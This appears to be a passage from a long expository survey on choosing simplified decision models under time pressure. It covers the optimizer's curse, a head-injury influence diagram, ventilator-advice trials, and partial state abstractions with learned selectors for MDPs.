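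When three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. This gap, called the expected disappointment, shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then more often has the highest estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised the original figures after a consultant found an error in the simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and the chance of choosing the best option is 73 per cent. With true values two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent.

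Suppose a library holds three models whose advice is always worth 0.68, and each model's prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction will average about 0.72 with three models and about 0.78 with thirty, so adding models makes the library look better without improving its advice. The average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, which is also why the expected value of refinement cannot be negative.

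The curse also affects each model's own recommendation. A model compares many treatment plans and recommends the one with the highest prediction, so that prediction is already likely to be too high. Choosing the model with the highest prediction then favors overestimates a second time.

An inflated estimate does not necessarily lead to a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes the curse as excessive optimism about the value of decisions that may still be the best available. This applies when all the models in the library are equally reliable. The program would then rank them sensibly, though it might spend time on computation when the doctor should act at once. But simplified models are rarely equally reliable. If A's advice is worth 0.60 and its predictions have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, then about 30 per cent of the time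 A will appear better than a model whose value is measured exactly as 0.68.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to adjust unreliable estimates more. With normal distributions, the adjusted value is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. Suppose the advice of models like these is worth 0.65 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 for A and 0.025 for B, then w is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B. A's prediction of 0.80 falls to 0.665, and B's prediction of 0.70 falls to 0.69. After subtracting the cost of delay at 0.03 per minute, A is worth 0.65, B 0.66 and C still 0.62, so the program correctly chooses B.

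The margin is narrow because the adjustment treats A's error as random, even though omitting brain damage always raises the prediction. The adjustment also requires an estimate of how large each model's errors tend to be, and the obvious way to get one is to compare the model's past predictions with those of a reference model or with patients' outcomes. The adjustment therefore makes a limited number of comparisons more useful but cannot replace them.

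### Accurate models can still overrate their plans

Predicting well is not enough to justify a model's self-grading, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. (The winner's curse is a closely related effect in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.) In a simplified example, the outcome improves steadily as a treatment increases to some level, then falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line fits almost all of the data but misses the fall.

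If the peak is at 99 per cent of the maximum treatment and outcomes run from 0 to 1, the line's mean squared error is only 0.003. The line's predicted outcome is highest at the maximum treatment, where it is 0.995, but the true outcome there is 0. An optimiser using the line therefore chooses a treatment in the small region where the line is badly wrong. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from using a straight line.

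Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, an application in which published studies had predicted employment gains of 22 to 75 per cent. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. When the same model was used to choose and evaluate the assignments, it still predicted gains of about 60 per cent. They also surveyed 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model and used it to improve a decision. Of these, 53 measured the improvement with a model, and 35 of those 53 used exactly the same model to choose and evaluate the decisions.

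Grading the decisions with a second model fitted to separate data is also not enough, because models with the same structure tend to have the same errors. In the medical library, a second model that omits brain damage would also give A's plan a value of 0.80. C is better for grading the plan because it includes what A leaves out.

Bastani and colleagues prefer to use real outcomes. An analyst can look at past cases where the decision matched the one the new policy would make, giving more weight to decisions that were less likely at the time. This works well if past decisions were made at random with known probabilities. It becomes unreliable when there are many possible decisions and few matching cases. The method is hard to apply to cardiac arrest because doctors choose treatments according to the patient's condition and rarely at random.

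### Who pays for the reference model?

Someone has to solve the reference model, but can do so before any patient needs treatment. In the constructed library, solving C for 1,000 simulated patients would take 4,000 minutes, or just under three days on one computer, plus the time to grade the plans from A and B. A hospital could do this once, or the supplier of the library could do it for many hospitals. Each patient who loses 0.03 for each minute of delay would then gain 0.065 compared with self-grading. Building C and finding its probabilities probably takes more work than solving it and grading the plans.

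If computers can solve C in advance for every patient who might arrive, the hospital could store C's recommendations and look them up, and it would have little reason to keep A and B. *Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams*, a paper published online in 2013, proposes something similar for teams making decisions under time pressure. Its algorithms turn an influence diagram into simple, near-optimal rules that people can follow without a computer.

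A library of unsolved models is therefore most useful when there are too many possible cases to solve in advance, but new cases are similar enough to earlier ones that the quality scores still apply. Solving a sample of cases takes less work than solving all of them, though the optimizer's curse can affect the sample too. The 2026 blog post describes a 2007 study by its author with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, which evaluated a random sample of the branches in a large decision tree. The most natural estimate of the tree's value was biased, and they tested two statistical corrections.

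A single average score for each model may also hide important differences between patients. Suppose half of the patients in the constructed example receive help immediately and half receive it late.

| Model | Value for early patients | Value for late patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

At 0.03 per minute, A is best for early patients, with a net value of 0.865, and B is best for late ones, at 0.51. Choosing by group gives an average of 0.6875, compared with 0.65 for always using B, but it takes more work in advance because each group needs enough solved cases for a reliable score.

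Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2018), in *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*, take this further by choosing a level of detail separately for each state and action in an MDP. A robot might ignore unlikely outcomes in an open room but consider all of them in a narrow corridor. In the worst case, the time their general method needs to find the best combination grows exponentially with the number of states, so they recommend faster approximate methods.

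They also use solved problems to correct a simplified model. If a model ignores some outcomes of an action, they change the action's cost to include the average effect of those outcomes. An exact correction requires solving the full problem, so their program solves small sample problems, learns how the corrections depend on features of the state, and applies what it learned to the new problem. In tests on a sailing problem, a corrected model that considered either one outcome or all of them was almost optimal in most cases and kept the time savings of a simplified model.

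The same correction could improve model A. In the invented survival figures, brain damage lowers the value of A's plan by 0.20 and of C's plan by 0.04. With these losses subtracted, the plans' values in A would be 0.60 and 0.74, and A would recommend C's plan. The doctor would have that plan after half a minute. If each minute of delay lowers the value by 0.03, the net value would be 0.725, well above the 0.65 for B. This works only if the losses learned from earlier cases also apply to the new patient. A patient who has gone without blood flow for longer than anyone in the sample may need a different correction, and A cannot detect that.

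## Intensive care and what a model asks of experts

Grading the models in the cardiac-arrest library requires a reference model with sensible numbers, and in a hospital, doctors have to supply most of those numbers from memory and judgement. *Decision analytic approach to severe head injury management* (Harmanec, Leong and colleagues, 1999) describes an influence diagram that had only ten nodes but needed 2,808 probabilities. The team, in Singapore, included Poh, who with Xiang proposed the library of stored models. The doctors managed to fill in every number, but the model's advice sometimes differed from their usual practice, and the team could not tell which was right.

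### Ten nodes and 2,808 probabilities

The team hoped to replace the paper guidelines in a neurosurgical intensive care unit with a program. After a severe head injury, rising pressure inside the skull can injure the brain a second time, so doctors try to keep that pressure low and blood flowing. The model describes a patient by four measurements, taken just before treatment and again an hour later:

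- the score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where lower means less responsive (3–5 or 6–8)
- the pressure that drives blood through the brain (at least 70 mm Hg, or lower)
- the pressure inside the skull (at most 20 mm Hg, or higher)
- the pupils (both, one or neither reacting briskly to light)

These allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patient states. With nine treatment options, including doing nothing, there are 216 combinations of state and treatment. The diagram needed 2,808 probabilities, or 13 for each combination. Listing the chance of all 24 possible outcomes for each combination would have taken 5,184, so the diagram reduced the number by less than half. An influence diagram needs fewer probabilities when the modeller can leave out arrows, but too little was known about how head injuries develop to leave out many.

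The head-injury model is already a drastic simplification. *Representing and Developing Temporally Abstracted Knowledge* (Aliferis, Cooper and colleagues, 1997) distinguishes four ways to simplify a medical model of change over time: take longer time steps, cover a shorter period, give variables fewer values, or replace a series of readings with a pattern such as a trend. The head-injury model covers a single hour and reduces each pressure to two values. It doesn't record trends, so a patient whose skull pressure has climbed from 10 to 19 looks the same as one whose pressure has stayed at 10.

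The doctors reasonably dropped the mildest category of coma score because they almost never saw such patients in the unit. This cut the number of combinations from 324 to 216. The one-hour limit was harder to defend because it ruled out long-acting treatments such as a barbiturate coma. Harmanec and colleagues concluded that a realistic model would have to cover a longer period to capture the effects of cooling the patient.

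### How the doctors supplied the numbers

The doctors sat at a computer with the analysts and estimated the probabilities directly, usually one treatment at a time. At a minute each, 2,808 estimates would take 47 hours. The team therefore skipped slower methods, such as inferring a probability from the bets a doctor would accept, and did not thoroughly check whether the estimates were consistent.

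The doctors often looked back at earlier answers before giving a new one. This can bias estimates towards the first number, but Harmanec and colleagues thought it kept the numbers consistent. They also report that doctors who attended together often gave the same figures and settled any disagreement with a short discussion. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because colleagues from one unit share training and habits, and doctors in the same room can hear each other's answers.

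Utilities were harder. The doctors struggled even to rank the patient states from best to worst, and the team judged it infeasible to give each one a number. It used a multiplicative utility function instead, which builds the value of a state from the values of its parts. For two measurements with utilities u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1, the function is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

A doctor sets the weight k₁ by comparing a gamble between the best and worst states with a patient who is normal only on the first measurement. If a 50 per cent chance of the best state seems equally good, k₁ is 0.5. With four measurements, the method needs five numbers (four weights and a value for having one brisk pupil) instead of 22. The shortcut assumes that trade-offs between some measurements do not depend on the others, and the team later had to reassess the weights to compensate for the approximation.

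Doctors usually judge the outcome of a head injury after six months in five grades, from complete recovery through two levels of disability and a vegetative state to death. The team found it very hard to put values on these grades, so it used the estimated probability of complete recovery instead. This measure leaves out the differences among the other four grades, so a treatment that saves a patient's life but leaves a moderate disability scores no higher than one that lets the patient die.

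### Advice that nobody could check

The solution assigns a treatment to each of the 24 states, but it fits into five rows:

| Coma score | Skull pressure | Blood pressure to the brain | Pupils | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Any | Any | Any | Drain fluid from the brain or give mannitol |
| 6–8 | High | Any | Any | Hyperventilate |
| 6–8 | Normal | Low | Any | Raise blood pressure |
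| 6–8 | Normal | Normal | Both brisk | Give fluids or raise blood pressure |
| 6–8 | Normal | Normal | One or none brisk | Drain fluid from the brain or give mannitol |

(In the third row, giving fluids appears to tie with raising blood pressure when both pupils are brisk.) The state of the pupils before treatment affects the choice only when the coma score is 6–8 and both pressures are normal. If the model had left out the pupils, the doctors would have faced 72 combinations instead of 216. But they had to supply all the numbers before they could learn that the pupils rarely mattered, and that finding is only as reliable as the numbers.

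Harmanec and colleagues say that the model's advice makes medical sense but does not fully match current practice. For example, the model never recommends doing nothing, but the doctors usually leave some of these patients alone. Harmanec and colleagues suggest that the model may be too simple, or that it leaves out the cost-effectiveness of treatment. The doctors' estimates or habits could also be wrong. The team had started collecting clinical data to find out.

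In a sensitivity analysis, the results were fairly stable when one input changed at a time. This suggests that isolated errors would have little effect, but the analysis would miss a shared bias. If the doctors overrated hyperventilation in general, up to 312 probabilities would be wrong in the same direction.

The team recommended that future software train doctors in decision analysis, check their estimates for bias, log every assumption and change, and store parts of models for reuse. It also proposed letting doctors make looser statements, such as that a probability is at least 0.3, which is enough to choose a treatment if the best choice changes at 0.2. Another option is to assume a simple rule for how causes combine. If five possible causes each act independently, a doctor can give five probabilities instead of 32. Harmanec and colleagues warn, however, that such approximations can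 distort the model.

They compare their work with Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting model that needed a similar number of probabilities. Forecasters understand the weather better than doctors understand head injuries, and they have more practice at giving probabilities. The difficulty in Singapore may therefore be typical of medicine rather than of decision models in general.

### Which details can go?

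Simplifying a model can make its probabilities harder for experts to estimate. In a hypothetical example, a treatment lowers skull pressure in 70 per cent of patients with a coma score of 6–8 and 40 per cent of those with a score of 3–5. Merging the two groups replaces these two probabilities with one, which could lie anywhere between 40 and 70 per cent depending on the mix of patients. A doctor who can picture each group now has to average over both, and the estimate may not hold in a hospital with a different mix.

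Aliferis and Cooper's thyroid models showed how much a coarser treatment of time can save. To judge whether such a saving is worthwhile, Aliferis and colleagues assign a "worth" to the user to each possible answer to each question of interest. By this measure, an abstraction can be excellent for one set of questions and useless for another. They cite earlier tests in which QMR, a diagnostic program that mostly does not represent time explicitly, did not perform significantly worse on cases with complicated histories.

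However, someone also has to supply the worths, and the head-injury model would need 216 of them, one for each treatment in each state. Aliferis and colleagues add that finding a provably optimal abstraction is very difficult because there are so many candidates, and they suggest ways to narrow the search.

### Asking doctors about delay

A model for urgent decisions also needs a measure of the harm caused by delay. Horvitz and Rutledge obtained this measure for Protos by asking the decision maker to imagine having the patient's condition and being offered an instant cure that carries some risk of immediate, painless death. The decision maker then says how high that risk could be before they would prefer treatment at a given time.

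Suppose the answer is 2 per cent if treatment can start now and 5 per cent if it can start only in ten minutes. The delay is then as bad as a 3 per cent risk of death, which is 30,000 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), or 50 for each second of delay. Doctors who struggle to rank patient states may find these questions no easier.

The answers have a large effect. In the example where a drop in blood pressure shortened the computation from 115 to 30 seconds, the program had raised the rate of decline in the benefit of treating heart failure from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent per second. A delay of 115 seconds removes 11 per cent of the benefit at the lower rate and would remove 60 per cent at the higher one. Rutledge, an emergency physician, supplied the medical judgements, so the tests show how Protos responds to one doctor's opinions.

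*Time-Critical Action*, a 1997 paper by Horvitz and Seiver that went online in 2013, reduces the number of questions. A full model would need probabilities for how a patient's condition changes from minute to minute. Horvitz and Seiver instead asked trauma experts to draw one curve for each type of injury, showing how the chance of survival falls as the patient takes longer to reach a trauma centre. From these curves, a program computes the expected cost of delayed action:

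ECDA = max_A Σ P(H | E) × u(A, H, t₀) − max_A Σ P(H | E) × u(A, H, t)

Here H is the injury, E the evidence and u the utility of action A when it starts at time t₀ or t. In their example, an unconscious motorcyclist most probably has severe permanent brain damage, which faster transport would not improve, but there is a 10 per cent chance of bleeding inside the skull, where speed matters. If half an hour's delay cut survival from 80 to 50 per cent in that case (constructed figures), the expected loss from the delay would be 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. If a second patient certainly had an injury for which the delay cut survival from 95 to 94 per cent, the loss would be only 0.01, so the motorcyclist should go first.

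The curves replace many small judgements with a few large ones, which are quicker to give but harder to check piece by piece. The model assigns each patient one main injury, so it can underestimate the urgency when a patient has several. Horvitz and Seiver demonstrate the method on the motorcyclist but don't test it against real patients' outcomes.

### Letting the patient's data choose the model

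Rutledge also worked on choosing between models. Rutledge and Shachter (1994), in *A method for the dynamic selection of models under time constraints*, start from the same obstacle as Xiang and Poh, that finding the best model for a time limit takes too long to be useful. Their method organises models of the heart and lungs in a graph and searches it:

1. Someone specifies how accurate the predictions must be for the model to be adequate.
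2. A belief network estimates the probability that each model is adequate before any fitting.
3. The program fits candidate models to the patient's measurements and updates those probabilities.
4. It selects the first adequate model it finds, then looks for a simpler one that is also adequate.

Rutledge and Shachter apply Simon's satisficing to models by accepting one that predicts accurately enough, whereas Xiang and Poh's rule subtracts a penalty for delay from decision quality. Rutledge and Shachter's method doesn't require a utility for each model, and it uses the patient's own measurements to help correct the experts' expectations. But it tests predictive accuracy rather than decision quality, and someone has to set the required level. Rutledge and Shachter describe the implementation as work in progress.

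The same field produced VentPlan, a program that recommends four settings for a mechanical ventilator. In *The design and implementation of a ventilator-management advisor*, Rutledge, Thomsen and colleagues (1993) explain that a belief network uses the diagnosis to estimate the patient's physiology. A mathematical model then predicts the effects of different settings, and a model of physicians' preferences ranks the settings. The researchers studied VentPlan on past ventilator changes in patients recovering from surgery. *A Decision Support System for Mechanical Ventilation* (Allerød, 2012) reports that development later stopped without a clinical evaluation on new patients.

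### Ten clinicians and the same ten patients

VentPlan's settings are optimal for a particular set of preferences, which raises the question of whose preferences to use. Allerød, Karbing and colleagues (2011), in *Variability of preference toward mechanical ventilator settings*, asked ten Danish intensive care clinicians to choose settings for the same ten simulated patients. A computer adviser also chose settings for each patient, bringing the total to 110 suggestions. The clinicians rated 33 per cent of these unacceptable and only 21 per cent good, and they did not agree on which were best or worst.

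The simulation gave every clinician the same data and the same predicted responses to a change in settings, so differences in information can't explain the disagreement. The clinicians probably disagreed because they weighed outcomes such as low oxygen and high pressure in the lungs differently. The result also suggests that the doctors in Singapore may have agreed partly because they had worked on the numbers together. If experts reject so much of each other's advice, their approval is a poor test of a simplified model, because even a program that copied one clinician perfectly would often seem wrong to the others.

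### What happened when hospitals used a model's advice

Outcomes in real patients can test a model without relying on opinion. Beacon, a commercial ventilator adviser, combines models of a patient's lungs, blood and breathing with a model of clinical preferences, much as VentPlan did. Rees and Karbing (2017) explain in *Determining the appropriate model complexity for patient-specific advice on mechanical ventilation* that Beacon's designers chose the level of detail so that a program could work out the models' parameters from bedside measurements.

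The standard research method for studying how gases pass between the lungs and the blood uses six inert gases and a model with 50 compartments. Beacon's model has two ventilated compartments, plus a share of blood that bypasses them. Estimating its three parameters requires one blood sample, readings at three to five oxygen levels, and routine measurements of breathing. The models also ignore short-lived changes, because doctors usually wait at least half an hour after adjusting a ventilator to see the effect. The available data, not solve time, limited the level of detail. Rees and Karbing remark that deciding what to leave out of a model is often harder than deciding what to include.

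Both men held shares in the company that makes Beacon, and both co-authored two randomised trials of it. The first, *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation* (Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues, 2024), compared Beacon's advice with usual care in five English hospitals. The researchers planned for 274 patients but analysed only 112, partly because the pandemic ended the trial early. Staff followed 88 per cent of the advice. The median time on a ventilator was 10.1 days with advice and 9.5 days without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

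Sixteen patients had dangerously low blood oxygen with the advice, compared with 33 without it. The article's text and tables disagree about which group had 54 patients and which had 58, but the gap is large either way. The comparison was one of dozens, and continuous monitoring showed no significant difference in the time patients spent with very low oxygen. Staff who received advice also adjusted the oxygen setting about twice as often, so closer attention could explain some of the benefit.

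*A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a physiological-model…* (Patel, Mumby and colleagues, 2024) randomised 95 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model's advice was meant to lower the driving pressure, the extra pressure that inflates the lungs with each breath. Among the 67 patients who could be analysed, driving pressure was 0.34 cm of water lower with the advice (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.22 lower to 1.54 higher). Some measures of gas exchange improved, one of them only among patients who did not need an artificial lung. Eighteen of the 48 patients in the advice group died, compared with 12 of the 47 others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

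Staff in this trial followed between 44 and 66 per cent of the advice, depending on the setting. The trial was designed to detect a 2 cm reduction in driving pressure. If following the advice achieved that reduction, and staff followed it 60 per cent of the time, the average reduction would be only about 1.2 cm. The results are compatible with a reduction of that size or with no effect.

Both trials test the whole system, including its sensors, physiological models, preferences and screen, and the willingness of staff to act on its advice. Neither compares one model with another, so they don't show whether Beacon's results would have been different with 50 compartments or only one. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups advice based on the same preferences but different physiological models.

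Such a trial would probably have to be much larger, because two versions of an adviser are likely to differ less than advice and no advice. The English trial needed 274 patients to detect a 30 per cent reduction in time on a ventilator. The number required grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 10 per cent reduction would take about 2,500 patients, or more than fifty years at the rate that trial recruited them. Researchers can compare models with less effort by using patient records, or quality measures that a program computes without experts. Patient records show how well each model predicts the effect of the settings that doctors chose, but not what would have happened under settings that nobody tried.

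## Robots that learn how much of a problem to simplify

A robot's designer can often compare models without asking experts, because a simulator can run each model's plan thousands of times and total the rewards. The same results can train a program to choose between models. In *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs*, Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) trained a program that decides, while a robot is operating, how much detail an MDP should keep. The program chooses among partial state abstractions, which keep some regions of a problem detailed and merge the states in others.

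### Mixing detailed and merged regions

Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues had introduced these models a year earlier in *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions*. A designer first divides the states of the full MDP into blocks. Merging each block into a single state produces an ordinary abstraction. A partially abstract MDP expands some blocks, restoring their original states, and leaves the others merged.

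Merging requires a weight ψ(s) for each state, which is the assumed probability that a robot somewhere in the block is in state s. For blocks B and C and an action a, the transition probability and reward are

T(B, a, C) = Σ ψ(s) × Σ T(s, a, s′), over s in B and s′ in C

R(B, a) = Σ ψ(s) × R(s, a), over s in B

The inner sum is the total chance of reaching any state in C, and the outer sum averages that chance over the possible starting states in B. No averaging is needed if the robot starts in a detailed state, and no adding is needed if it ends in one, so the model keeps the original probability between two detailed states.

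The test problem is a satellite that circles the Earth and photographs points of interest. At each step it moves one cell east. It can also move its camera one row north or south, take a photo, or do nothing. The reward for a photo depends on the weather over the point.

In a constructed example, the weather is clear and a block of three by three cells has a point worth 9 in its centre cell. With equal weights, a photo in the merged model earns a reward of 9/9 = 1 wherever the camera points. Only the three cells in the eastern column lead out of the block, so the satellite has a one-in-three chance of leaving at each step in the model, although it actually leaves after exactly three steps.

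A satellite using the merged model takes photos all the way across. The model predicts a total reward of 3, because the satellite stays for three steps on average. This is correct on average if the camera is equally likely to start in any row, since the satellite earns 9 when the camera starts in the middle row and 0 otherwise. With the block expanded, the satellite can move its camera to the middle row in the first step and take the photo in the second, so it always earns 9. The merged model's plan therefore earns only a third of the available reward on average, even though the model predicts the plan's value correctly.

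Equal weights suit this block because the satellite crosses each column once. In general, the right weights depend on how the robot will move, which it has not yet planned.

Nashed and colleagues prove a lower bound on the quality of the resulting plans when the states in each block are similar. For every action, any two states in a block must have rewards within ε of each other, and so must their chances of moving to any given block. A cautious planning method then does at least as well as the worst case calculated for the fully merged model. This bound doesn't help with the satellite because the states in its blocks differ too much. A state in the eastern column always leaves the block and one in the western column never does, so their chances of leaving differ by 1, the largest possible difference. The support for using the method on the satellite therefore comes from experiments.

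Adding detail does not always improve such a bound either. In *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*, Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues found MDPs where it does not. They had firmly expected an improvement, because added detail never makes the bound worse in planning problems without chance.

### Planning one block at a time

The satellite uses partially abstract MDPs as follows:

1. Before starting, it solves the fully merged model and stores the recommended actions as a default.
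2. When it enters a new block, it expands that block and any others that its expansion strategy selects.
3. It solves the resulting model and stores the new actions for the current block. If the planner fails or runs out of time, it keeps the default actions.
4. It acts until it enters another new block, then returns to the second step.

Blocks group states by weather as well as position, so a change in the weather can also put the satellite in a new block. In one example, the full problem has 45,927 states and the merged one has 672. Expanding a single block adds fewer than 300 states. Solving each partially abstract model took 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the time needed to solve the full problem.

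Each plan takes 0.2 per cent of the time needed to solve the full problem, so 500 plans take as long as solving it once. A satellite that eventually entered all 672 blocks would therefore save no time overall. It would still start sooner, because it has to wait only for the merged model and the first partial one.

Nashed and colleagues compared three expansion strategies. The naive strategy expands only the current block. The greedy one also expands adjacent blocks that contain a point of interest, if they have the same merged weather level. The proactive one looks two blocks away and also expands the blocks in between. Looking ahead is useful because the camera takes time to move. If the point worth 9 were in the western column, the satellite would need its camera in the right row on arrival, and the naive strategy would account for this too late.

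They tested the strategies on twelve versions of the problem, with between 288 and 110,592 states, running each trial for 5,000 steps. The method had some initial overhead, but on large problems it was several orders of magnitude faster than solving the full MDP, taking minutes instead of hours. The greedy and proactive strategies earned nearly as much reward as an optimal agent on average and seldom did much worse. However, the largest version had only ten trials, and all twelve belong to one kind of problem. Results also varied between trials. Nashed and colleagues suspect this is because each strategy suits some arrangements of points better than others. If so, a satellite that could switch strategies would do better than one with a fixed strategy.

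### Measured quality at six levels of abstraction

Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues (2008), in *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions*, measured how quality falls as a model gets simpler. They used an empty 100-by-100 grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions.

The program pairs cells that lead to similar places, then looks for a short plan that leads from either cell in a pair to a neighbouring pair. If the plan's cost or chance of success depends too much on the starting cell, the program splits the pair. It can then pair the pairs to create a higher level. If every state were paired at each level, five levels would reduce 10,000 states to about 313.

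Level 0 keeps all the cells but treats every move as certain. This alone cut planning time to between 0.5 and 0.73 per cent of a leading exact solver's, with plans only slightly worse than optimal. Higher levels were faster still but produced worse plans. Each level from 0 to 5 had at least one setting that no other setting beat on both speed and plan quality, so the best level depends on how much delay matters.

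On this grid, ignoring chance produced most of the time savings, and merging states added comparatively little. Ignoring chance is fairly safe there because a failed move sets the agent back only a step or two, but it was disastrous for Pineda and Zilberstein's car, which could get a flat tyre far from a spare.

The losses were larger elsewhere, with plans about 25 per cent worse than optimal on grids and 40 per cent worse on a simulated river with a current and a fork, under typical settings. Planning was about 30 and 800 times as fast, respectively. Isaza and colleagues describe their solutions as near-optimal, which seems generous for the river. When moves failed more often, the plans got worse but the speed advantage grew. On maps from two commercial video games, where crowded passages slow the agent down, a single level of merging saved time and kept the quality of the plans high.

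Building the abstraction took about 100 seconds for the 10,000-cell grid, but an agent can reuse it for any destination.

### The metalevel MDP

A robot that repeatedly decides how much detail to use faces a second decision problem in addition to the original. A metalevel MDP describes this second problem. Its actions are computations, plus the option to stop computing and act on the result. In the version that Callaway and colleagues use, a state is the agent's current beliefs, and the transition probabilities describe how a computation might change them. Each computation has a negative reward that reflects the resources it uses. Stopping earns the expected utility of the best action under the current beliefs.

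In one of their tests, which is simple enough to follow by hand, an agent has to predict which of two outcomes will occur. It scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The agent starts with no idea which outcome is more likely, and each computation produces one piece of evidence for one of them.

In this constructed calculation, the agent has already found one piece of evidence for the first outcome. That outcome now has a probability of 2/3, so predicting it is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Another computation has a 2/3 chance of supporting the same outcome, which would raise the value to 0.50. It has a 1/3 chance of producing a tie, which is worth 0. The average is still 0.33, so the computation looks worthless. But after a tie, the agent could compute once more and reach a value of 0.20. This plan is worth

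2/3 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.40

and takes 4/3 computations on average. It is better than stopping if each computation costs less than 0.05.

With a limit of 29 computations, this metalevel MDP has only 465 possible belief states, so Callaway and colleagues solved it exactly. They also trained a policy that weighs a few simple estimates of the value of information. It came within 5.2 per cent of the optimum for every penalty on computation they tried. On average, it did 20 per cent better than a policy that treats each computation as the last.

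The metalevel MDP for choosing abstractions is far too large to solve exactly, because its state would have to include the robot's situation, its current plan and the MDP it is trying to solve. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities either, because that would require knowing how likely each abstraction is to improve the plan by each possible amount.

Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, does not need those probabilities. In one common form, the program keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the total future reward from choosing a in state s. It makes a choice, receives a reward r, observes the next state s′ and adjusts the estimate:

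q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α × (r + max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a))

The step size α controls how far each experience shifts the estimate. Because the estimate includes the best value available in the next state, a choice can have a high estimate because of what it makes possible later, as with the second computation in the prediction task. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which can generalise to states it wasn't trained on.

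### The learned selector

The selector that Nashed and colleagues trained chooses among different abstractions of an MDP. Its input is several quickly computed measures that summarise where the rewards are and how the states connect, rather than the whole MDP. It is trained to maximise time-dependent utility, which accounts for both the quality of a policy and the time spent computing it.

A constructed example shows the possible gain from using a selector. A robot spends half its time in crowded areas and half in empty ones. It can expand one, four or twelve blocks before making each plan, and each second of planning carries a penalty of 0.01.

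| Blocks expanded | Planning time | Quality, crowded | Quality, empty | Net value, crowded | Net value, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 4 s | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 12 s | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The best fixed choice is to expand four blocks, which gives an average net value of 0.905. A selector that expands four blocks in crowded areas and one in empty areas averages 0.915. One second of planning would cancel this gain of 0.01, so the selector is worth using only if it takes less than a second to compute its inputs and make its choice.

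The gain from using a selector also depends on the penalty for delay. At 0.05 per second, expanding one block is best in both areas, and with no penalty, expanding twelve is always at least as good, so a selector brings no gain in either case.

On a standard benchmark domain, the trained selector outperformed several baselines and a strong heuristic. The comparison with the heuristic matters most, because a designer who can get the same result from a simple rule has no reason to train a network. But success on one domain does not show how often training the selector would be worthwhile elsewhere.

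The idea of choosing an abstraction during a task is older. In *Efficient Abstraction Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Whiteson and Kester gave a learning agent extra internal actions that each select an abstraction. MIT CSAIL describes a 2020 method called CAMPs, which learns abstractions suited to particular contexts. For example, a robot that has decided to stay out of the kitchen can ignore everything in it.

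Other researchers have trained similar controllers to adjust the planning algorithm instead of the model. In *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*, Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to adjust an anytime planner's settings while it runs. Budd and colleagues (2024) continued this work with learned performance profiles.

### Rewards without an optimal solution

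Training the selector requires a score for each choice. In their satellite tests, Nashed and colleagues added up the rewards that each plan earned in the simulator and divided the total by what an optimal agent would earn. As with the cardiac-arrest models, the value that an abstraction predicts for its own plan is an unsuitable score. Nashed and colleagues point out that merging states can change the scale of the predicted values.

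This ratio makes different problems comparable, but calculating it requires an optimal solution. Some of the full satellite problems were infeasible to solve, so Nashed and colleagues could only project how long they would take. A designer could train the selector on small problems, where optimal values are available, but its choices might not remain good on large ones.

A reward based on improvement avoids the problem. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein, 2022) uses one for a different decision, how far to rely on a model. The agent learns to predict its environment and practises on imagined sequences of events, called rollouts. Long rollouts provide more practice for each real experience, but prediction errors build up with every step.

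A second program adjusts the rollout length at regular intervals. It can multiply the length by 1.5, halve it or leave it unchanged, rounding up or down to a whole number of steps. Its inputs are the current length, the remaining budget of real experience, the agent's recent performance and two measures of the model's error. Both measures are signed, so the program can distinguish an optimistic model from a pessimistic one.

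If J is the agent's average score, the reward for each adjustment is the change in J since the last one. Over a whole training run, the intermediate scores cancel:

(J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_n − J_(n−1)) = J_n − J₀

The starting score J₀ does not depend on the adjustments, so maximising the total reward also maximises the final score. This does not require knowing the best possible score.

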